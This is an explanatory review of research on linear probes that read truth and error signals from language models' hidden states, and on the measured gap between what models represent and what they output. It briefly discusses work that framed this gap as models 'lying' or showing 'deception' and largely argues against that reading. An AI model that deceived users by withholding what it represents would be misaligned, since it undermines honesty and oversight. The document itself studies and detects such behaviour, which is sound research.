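# What Language Models Represent Internally but Do Not Say, and How the Gap Changes with Model Size

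## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that users don't see, and those numbers sometimes separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's replies do. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. Across 1,200 trials, half the conclusions were valid and half contained a single edit that broke the inference. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on half of them. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal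 numbers scored a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one about 96% of the time.

Here, a model "knows" something if an outside classifier can read it from the model's internals. The word does not imply that the model believes the information or decided to withhold it.

### From text to hidden states and back

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, usually mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. In either model, a 100-token question produces about 3,200 hidden states.

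After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and starts again. The logit margin for a YES/NO question is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. If only those two tokens are allowed, greedy decoding gives YES whenever the margin is above zero.

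A model uses a great deal of information to choose each token, and most of it does not appear in the output. The model can produce a false sentence without anything like an intention to mislead, even when its hidden states mark the finished sentence as false. Azaria and Mitchell list three ways this can happen. First, the model cannot go back and change a token it has generated. In their example, a sentence about the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine reads "located in the republic of", which rules out the true completion because Morocco is a kingdom, and the model continues with "Niger". Second, the probability of a true statement may be split among many phrasings, so that a single false phrasing is more likely than any one of them. Third, sampling may select a false completion by chance.

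### How a probe works

The classifier in the opening example is a probe. In its usual linear form it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights with one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as a probability, for instance the probability that a conclusion is valid. To train the probe, researchers run the language model on examples with known labels, save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out high for the valid cases and low for the rest. The language model itself does not change. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies.

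The probe has to be tested on examples it was not trained on, because its score on the training examples would mean little, and the choice of what to hold out matters. Villuri and colleagues made their logic questions by writing out each of 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. A random split would have put the same structure in both the training and test sets, so they trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Azaria and Mitchell similarly held out whole topics, training on statements about animals or companies and testing on statements about cities.

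The usual summary of a probe's scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It equals the probability that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect answers score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four correct–incorrect pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

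AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all four leaves it at 0.75. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. The same four scores give two right verdicts out of four with a cut-off of 0.5, and three with a cut-off of 0.3. A model that answers YES to everything gives every case the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC of its replies is 0.5.

### The gap, absolute and relative

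Let $I$ stand for internal knowledge, meaning how well the hidden states separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and $E$ for external knowledge, meaning how well the model's output separates them. The gap is

$$G = I - E$$

with both terms measured on the same questions in the same unit. For Qwen3-0.6B, taking its written replies as the output, the gap is 0.964 − 0.5 = 0.464 in AUROC. In accuracy it is 89.8% − 50%, or 39.8 percentage points. "Output" can mean the text or the token probabilities behind it, and the choice affects $G$ a good deal. A one-word verdict keeps only the sign of the logit margin and discards its size, so a gap measured against the text can hold information that was already sitting in the output probabilities.

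Some researchers divide the gap by external knowledge and report a relative gap:

$$R = \frac{I - E}{E}$$

Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out* (2025), measure factual knowledge with a score they call K and state the gap as a percentage: on average 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. Percentages of this kind are easy to misread when the models differ in size. Here are two invented models, scored by the share of questions on which the correct answer comes out on top:

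| Invented model | $I$ | $E$ | Absolute gap $G$ | Relative gap $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |

From the small model to the large one, the absolute gap $G$ grows by half and the relative gap $R = G/E$ falls by half. Both descriptions are correct. As long as external knowledge $E$ improves with size, a shrinking absolute gap implies a shrinking relative gap, because $G$ falls while $E$ rises. The relative gap can also shrink while the absolute gap grows, as in this example, so a smaller relative gap doesn't show that the absolute gap has shrunk.

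The scale's limits also affect the gap. Neither $I$ nor $E$ can exceed 1, so once internal knowledge is close to 1, any further gain in external knowledge narrows the gap, whatever is happening inside the model. A useless output has an AUROC of 0.5, so a relative gap in AUROC seldom exceeds 100%, whereas a relative gap in a measure that starts at zero has no such cap.

### Decoding an answer, an error or a doubt

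Researchers use "the model knows" for three different findings, and the differences are larger than the shared phrase suggests.

A probe can sometimes recover the answer itself. This is easy for yes/no questions, because classifying the conclusion as true or false answers the question. Open questions are harder, because a probe that outputs one number cannot output a name or a date, so researchers commonly give it candidate answers to score. *LUMOS* (2026) joins a multiple-choice question to each of its four options in turn, scores the hidden state at the last token with a truthfulness classifier, and picks the option with the highest score. If the right option wins consistently on new questions, the model's hidden states favor the right answer among the four options supplied, which is closer to recognition than to recall.

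In other experiments the probe only scores whether a given answer is correct. A low score for the statement that Tiztoutine is in Niger would indicate an error without identifying Morocco as the correct country. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one identifies the other, so results from yes/no questions should not be assumed to hold for open ones.

The weakest finding is that a probe can read a model's uncertainty, which does not show that the model has the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) contains a clean example, from models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. On responses that had not yet stated any answer after 48 tokens, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a probe on surface features of the text. Part of the signal may just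 be the difficulty of the question, since a classifier that looked only at which words occurred in the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned language model reading the visible text did better still.

There is evidence that a model holds the right answer only when that answer can be decoded from its internal representations. An error detector and a doubt detector can both work very well on a model that has no better answer than the one it gave.

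### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe is itself trained, so with enough examples it may learn the task while relying little on what the model computed. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small non-linear network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network scored only 0.1 points higher on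 the real task but was far better at memorizing, which is a strong argument for linear probes.

Truth is a property of whole statements, however, and Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to extend a control built on single words to sentences. Researchers have therefore improvised their own controls. Azaria and Mitchell, who use a non-linear network as their classifier, shuffled their true/false labels at random. The classifier then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so memorization alone does not explain its performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position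 alone. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

A probe that passes such controls may still not have found something general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of the statements, and the results support the view that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance.

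The comparison behind the gap is also unfair, because the probe gets labeled examples of the task and the model usually gets none. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how much this matters by fine-tuning GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, on question–answer pairs and then asking it questions directly. The fine-tuned model beat the probe on two of three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and lost by 1.7 on the third. Some of what looks like concealed knowledge therefore comes from training the probe on the task.

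The model may also make no use of the information a probe finds. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's output to the model's next token. Belinkov reviews experiments that test for use by altering the hidden states. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the states in the direction a probe indicated, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects on sentences designed to test that, so it was using the feature there. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech and found that erasing a property with a high probe score did not always make word prediction much worse. A truth signal that plays no part in producing answers still adds to $I$ and therefore to the gap, but it is hard to describe it as something the model failed to express.

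### Origins, 2022–2023

The idea took its present form in December 2022, when Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in hidden states without using labels. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", subtracted the average hidden state of each group so that the probe could not just read the last word, and searched for a probe whose two probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ minimize $[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$. The first term makes the probabilities sum to 1 and the second stops both from settling at 0.5. Averaged over five models, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt opened with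 wrongly answered questions, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge when its output became misleading, but Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) restates a later objection, that the most prominent remaining difference between the two versions of a question need not be knowledge.

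Azaria and Mitchell returned to labeled data in 2023, using 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. On topics left out of training, their classifier averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, while OPT-6.7b itself, prompted with labeled examples, was about 54% accurate. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the classifier reached at most 64% with a cut-off of 0.5, and 71% when Azaria and Mitchell chose the cut-off using 30% of those sentences and tested on the rest. Their paper's title describes the model as lying, and Liu and colleagues tested that interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate than the outputs in every comparison, by under a point for GPT-J on one set of yes/no questions and by more than 20 points on CREAK, a set of factual claims. Much of this advantage came from better calibration, with the probes unsure where the outputs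 were confidently wrong. Cases in which a probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, which earlier work had called deception, were common only on CREAK. On the other two datasets, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

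## Wrong answers from models whose hidden states signal the error

Early probing experiments mostly tested statements and answers that researchers had written. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) applied probes to the more usual case, in which a person asks an open question and the model replies with a sentence or a paragraph. Later studies have built on its method and disputed its interpretation of the results.

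Orgad and colleagues worked with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The ten datasets included trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic word problems (Math), film casts, the sentiment of film reviews, and Winobias, a set of pronoun puzzles. Each Winobias sentence mentions two professions, and the model has to identify which one "he" or "she" refers to. The models answered in free text with greedy decoding. For nearly all the datasets, the researchers counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They left out refusals and trained linear probes to predict from a hidden state whether the answer was right. They call every kind of error a hallucination, a word that other researchers often reserve for invented facts.

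### Probing the answer itself

In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", changing the word "Hartford" would change whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens. To find them, they searched the response for the reference answer and, where it was missing, had Mistral-7B-Instruct copy out the short answer. Earlier work had usually probed the last token of the question or of the response. These may not be the best places to look for a signal about whether "Hartford" is correct, because the model computes the question's hidden states before it has produced any answer, and by the end of a long response it is writing about something else.

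Moving the probe to the last exact answer token raised its AUROC in nearly every case. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC rose from 0.71 at the end of the response to 0.85 on TriviaQA, from 0.74 to 0.92 on Math, and from 0.82 to 0.92 on Winobias. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose by only 0.02 on TriviaQA, but by 0.13 on Math and 0.07 on Winobias. A good part of the signal is present before the model answers. On TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the question reached 0.76 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues take this early signal to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question.

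These gains compare one probe with another, so they do not measure the gap. Orgad and colleagues also computed 14 scores from the model's outputs. Twelve are the mean, minimum or maximum of the logits or probabilities, taken over the whole response or over the exact answer tokens. The other two are versions of P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the last exact answer token minus the AUROC of the best of these 14 scores.

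| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 − 0.85 = −0.01 | 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12 | 0.89 − 0.58 = 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 | 0.92 − 0.75 = 0.17 | 0.92 − 0.59 = 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 − 0.82 = 0.00 | 0.96 − 0.78 = 0.18 | 0.91 − 0.53 = 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 − 0.79 = 0.04 | 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06 | 0.93 − 0.65 = 0.28 |

On trivia, the base models have no gap, because the probability of the answer tokens detects errors as well as the probe does. Mistral-7B-Instruct has a gap almost entirely because its output score is 0.10 lower than the base model's, while the probe's score hardly differs. Instruction tuning may distort token probabilities and leave the signal in the hidden states intact, although the two versions also received different prompts. Winobias is at the other extreme, with output scores little better than chance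 and a gap of around 0.3 in all four models.

### Thirty answers to the same question

To see what caused the errors, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers.

A question is consistently correct if at least half of the 30 answers are right, and consistently incorrect if at least half are the same wrong answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. A question has two competing answers if the right one and a wrong one each appear at least five times, with counts no more than five apart. When asked for the only letter that appears in none of the names of the 50 American states, the model answered Q 15 times and X 15 times. Other questions get more than ten different answers. When asked who wrote the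 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the model gave more than 20 names, including the right one, Frederick Forsyth, once. In the last type, the model refuses to answer in at least half of the samples. The types can overlap, and together they cover 96% of this model's errors on TriviaQA.

A single greedy answer does not show these differences, but probes can partly detect them from its hidden states. On TriviaQA, probes identified questions that a model answered in many different ways with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. For questions that it consistently answered incorrectly, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. The probes are therefore better at detecting guessing than stable mistakes, which limits their use for catching errors, because repeated sampling already exposes guessing, while a model that repeats the same mistake appears confident.

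### Letting the probe choose

The next step provides the main evidence that a model can encode a right answer while giving a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues used the error-detection probe to score all 30 sampled answers and chose the highest-scoring one. They compared this with the greedy answer, a random choice from the 30, and a majority vote. The accuracies for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA were as follows.

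| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Consistently incorrect, right answer sampled at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, right one sampled at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Mostly refusals | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28% |

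In the third row, the majority vote fails by definition, so the fair comparison is with a random choice, and the probe raises accuracy from 15% to 53%. On the World Heritage question, for example, the probe correctly scored the single Blaenavon answer above all 29 Caerleon answers. When asked for the only property south of the Thames on the British Monopoly board, the model answered Coventry Street 17 times and Old Kent Road three times, and the probe correctly chose Old Kent Road.

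Splitting the results by error type makes the effect look larger than it is overall. The types are based on how often the model answers correctly, so the split isolates the questions on which majority voting must fail. The probe does worse than voting on the questions where voting can hardly go wrong (89% against 99%). Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe beat voting by 4 points in Mistral-7B-Instruct and by 2 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tied with voting in the base Llama and lost by 3 points in the base Mistral, where it chose the right answer for only 27% of the questions that the model consistently answered incorrectly, against 20% for a random choice.

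The probe did better on the other two datasets. On Math, it beat the vote by 8 to 13 points in three of the models and tied at 91% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Winobias, it raised the base models' accuracy from 69% and 73% with greedy decoding to 83% and 84%, though each question has only two professions to choose from.

In all of these cases, the model had produced the right answer at least once. When it never did, the probe had no right answer to select, and accuracy was zero. The result is therefore about recognizing a right answer among the model's own attempts. This is weaker than ranking it first among all the candidates, which is the test in the next section. Orgad and colleagues present the experiment as a way to diagnose errors, not to fix them. They suggest that training for likely text may override whatever favors true text, but they did not test this.

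### Probes that fail on other tasks

A general truth signal should let a probe trained on trivia catch errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They scored each test by the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that got everything backwards also counted as finding a signal. Most results were above 0.5, consistent with earlier reports of a universal truth direction.

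But most of that success can be achieved without a probe, by using the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which can be read from the output without training. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted this method's AUROC from the probes', little was left. Some transfer remained between tasks that require similar skills, such as the trivia and film-cast questions, or the various tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several "skill-specific" ways rather than one, and they advise caution in using these probes on new kinds of input.

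The practical advice is sound, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion about the models. A probe trained on one dataset may rely on features specific to that dataset even if the model also has a truth signal shared across datasets. Orgad and colleagues mention training on more varied data as a way to improve transfer. Their results do show that a high score on one dataset does not prove the probe has found a general truth signal.

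### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the hidden states such probes read mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, rather than whether its answer is right. Answers that draw on this learning are usually right, but a model can also learn a misleading association. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned little about the subject but answers anyway, as when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

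To sort actual errors, they took 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates from the public database Wikidata and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete them. They then reran each prompt while blocking the attention that passes information from the tokens of the person's name to other tokens. They labeled an error "associated" if this changed the model's next-token probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

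Inside the model, associated errors closely resemble correct answers. In LLaMA, a measure of how well two groups of hidden states separate (1 means well apart, 0 means overlapping) was 0.397 for unassociated errors against correct answers and 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers. The sorting rule explains part of this similarity, because the errors it selects as associated are those that depend on the person's name at least as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states directly.

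Associated errors are therefore harder to detect. In LLaMA, a probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but reached only 0.69 for associated errors. For associated errors, probes on the hidden state of the person's name and on attention scored 0.65 and 0.58. The two methods that do not look inside the model scored lowest, with 0.49 for the probability of the answer token and 0.48 for the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page.

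Associated errors are also more common in answers about well-known people, whom users are more likely to ask about. They made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the best-known people and 1% of its answers about the least-known. Training the model to refuse didn't solve the problem either. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new prompts that led to such errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It refused about the same share, 29.5%, of prompts it had answered correctly. Fine-tuning on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

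### Signals from the question and from the answer

Probes may respond to different signals in different cases. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these signals in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They trained a probe to detect wrong answers, then blocked later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it did not.

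Two further tests supported the division. When Luo and colleagues replaced a question's key words with those of another question, the probe's prediction flipped much more often in question-anchored cases. When they deleted the question and fed the model only its answer, the probe's estimate changed a great deal in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Question-anchored cases tended to involve better-known subjects and had more correct answers. They infer that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has the relevant knowledge, and that otherwise the signal comes from patterns in the answer.

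The link with accuracy could also arise because, without the question, the probe tends to label every answer as wrong. The labels that flip would then be mostly those that started as "right", and since the probe is usually correct, the answers in that group would be more accurate whichever pathway was involved. The division still has some practical value. Training a separate probe for each group and weighting them by a third probe's prediction of which group applies raised the AUROC in Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. An ordinary pair of probes combined in the same way reached 0.891.

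The answer-anchored cases are harder to reconcile with the idea that models know more than they show. If the signal remains when the question is removed, it is unlikely to depend on whether the answer fits the question. It may reflect false claims within a longer answer, or just wording typical of a guess, and a classifier that reads only the visible text might pick up some of the same cues.

These results partly fit the recall account. Question-anchored cases resemble those where the model draws on what it has learned about a subject, and answer-anchored cases resemble unassociated errors, since both of the latter occur with obscure subjects. But Luo and colleagues did not separate out errors that rest on a misleading association, so their results don't show whether the question-anchored signal can distinguish "Chicago" from "Honolulu".

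### Judging answers the model did not write

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports far higher scores than any of these. Quantized models store their weights with fewer bits, here four per weight, so they fit on a cheap graphics card. In three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes reached 0.904 to 1.000 AUROC on four datasets. Non-linear probes scored at most 0.01 higher. Methods that sample several answers and measure how much they disagree scored close to chance, at 0.541 or below.

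The benchmarks, not the models, supplied the answers in this experiment, usually one right and one wrong for the same question. The probe read the hidden states that the model computed while processing these answers. The sampling methods received only the question, so they could not determine which of the two answers was paired with it. Aiersilan points this out and does not count it as a fault in the methods.

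Right and wrong supplied answers may also differ in ways other than truth. On HaluEval, where a language model wrote the wrong answers, one number computed from attention in the first layer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating when the accompanying passage supports the answer. But attention can also spread more widely over a longer text, so a difference in length could have a similar effect. Finding such a strong signal in the first layer is a reason to suspect that it reflects something simpler than knowledge.

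TruthfulQA seems a harder test because its wrong answers imitate common misconceptions, but the linear probes still reached 0.904 to 0.915. The probes may be detecting truth or just how the benchmark words its answers, since each dataset had 400 items and no probe was tested on a dataset other than its own. The experiment does show that the signal remains readable when the weights are stored at low precision. It doesn't measure the gap between what the model represents and what it says, because it never scores the supplied answers by the model's own probabilities or by asking the model about them.

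### How much of the claim survives

Taking the recall objection into account lowers the probe's score but doesn't close the gap. With token probability as the output, the gap in LLaMA is 0.07 (0.93 − 0.86) for unassociated errors and 0.20 (0.69 − 0.49) for associated ones, based on figures from Cheang and colleagues. In Mistral the gaps are 0.03 and 0.17. Associated errors are harder to detect, yet the gap is wider for them because the output probabilities are useless there while the hidden states retain a little information. A better probe might find more, since this one read only the last layer and Orgad and colleagues usually got their best results from the middle to later layers.

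The choice among 30 answers is also hard to explain by recall alone. If the hidden states registered only whether the model recognizes the subject of a question, every answer to that question would get much the same score, and the probe could not score Blaenavon above Caerleon. Even if Blaenavon scored higher because it has the stronger association with the question, the probe would still be detecting something that the output failed to reflect, since the model's sampling favored Caerleon by 29 to 1. Applying the attention test of Cheang and colleagues to those sampled answers would help show whether recall explains the choice.

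Most of the larger gaps are on arithmetic and pronoun puzzles, which depend even less on recall. The more serious doubt about those gaps is that a probe trained on labeled examples may have learned part of the task itself, a concern Liu and colleagues raised by fine-tuning GPT2-XL.

In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, hidden states often carry information about errors that the output probabilities lack, though the base models showed no such extra information on trivia. In the instruction-tuned models, this information sometimes identifies a correct answer that the model rarely gives. These findings support a much narrower claim than "LLMs know more than they show", and the evidence does not support a general internal sense of what is true. The signal is weakest when a false answer is based on something the model has learned.

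## Factual answers a model ranks first internally but does not produce

Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, so it could only pick an answer the model had already given. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and checked whether a probe ranked it above all the wrong ones. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts.

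### Ranking every pair of answers

The paper measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks the possible answers to a question about it. Suppose a question $q$ has a set $A$ of correct answers (one entity, in all its wordings) and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number. K is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

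$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. The average of K\* over a set of questions is the share on which every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

K is similar to AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. Most of the experiments described so far pooled answers to many questions, so a probe could do well by giving low scores to every answer to a hard question. That strategy would not raise K, because it does not separate the right answer to a question from the wrong ones. Unlike AUROC, K counts ties as failures.

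A score is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score $T$ satisfies

$$\bar{K}(T) > \max_{S \in \mathcal{E}} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

where $\bar{K}$ is the average of K over the facts, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all external scores, and $\Delta$ is a margin for statistical noise. One good internal score is enough, but it has to beat every possible external score. No experiment can check them all, so Gekhman and colleagues used three.

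$P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model, when asked $q$, generates exactly the answer $a$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it tends to be lower for longer answers. The length-normalized form corrects for this by taking the $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For the third score, P(True), the model had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".

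### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One test question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for the candidate answers in Gemma-2-9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | $P(a \mid q)$ | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
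| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Under $P(a \mid q)$, "Volvo" outranks three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8. Normalizing for length moves "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" outranks two, so K is 5/8. Only the probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, which makes it the only method with a K\* of 1.

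The probe can achieve a perfect K without being confident. Its highest score is 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six candidates, and "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015. The result also depends on which candidates are on the list. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" had been the only two, all four scores would have ranked them correctly. Taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples makes the test harder because it adds plausible mistakes such as "BMW".

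### How the experiment worked

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. They kept four relations whose answers are hard to guess and easy to grade: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They left out relations such as capital cities, which a model can guess from about 200 options, and building locations, which are harder to grade because a model can name either the city or the country. About 1,700 test questions remained for each model.

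For each question, the researchers took one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones. For 64% of the questions, the samples did not include the dataset's own answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong.

Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, graded the answers by comparing each one with the dataset's answer in a fixed series of steps. Simple text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because the models often worded them differently. Based on a manual check of 1,080 grades, an estimated 91% to 100% of the answers graded as correct were correct. Grading errors affect K\* more than K, because one wrong grade can change K\* from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

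### Why the probe learned from facts the model knows

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it processed a question and a candidate answer. When a probe is trained on a model's own answers to many questions, the right answers mostly concern subjects the model has learned about, and the wrong ones mostly concern subjects it has not. Cheang and colleagues suspect that a probe can then succeed just by detecting whether the model has learned about the subject. Detecting this does not help the probe choose between two answers to the same question.

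Gekhman and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. The greedy answer served as the correct example. For the incorrect example, they sampled more answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and picked a wrong one. Because the two examples share a question, knowing the subject does not help to tell them apart. The training set had 2,000 such questions, 500 for each relation, and shared no facts with the test set. The probe did almost as well when trained on half as many questions.

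A correct greedy answer can be a lucky guess, so the method only ensures that the model knows most of the training facts. The study did not test whether the usual training method would have given worse results.

### The size of the gap

The probe scored higher than all three external scores on both K and K\* in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The relative gap in K averaged 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. Because K cannot exceed 1, a 57% gap requires the best external K to be below about 0.64. Gemma's larger gap may partly reflect weaker external scores rather than richer hidden states.

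P(True) was the best external score in every combination. In Llama it came fairly close to the probe, while the other two scores were far behind. Llama can often recognize a correct answer when shown one, even one it would rarely generate. A user could draw out this knowledge with a different prompt, so it does not count as hidden under the paper's definition.

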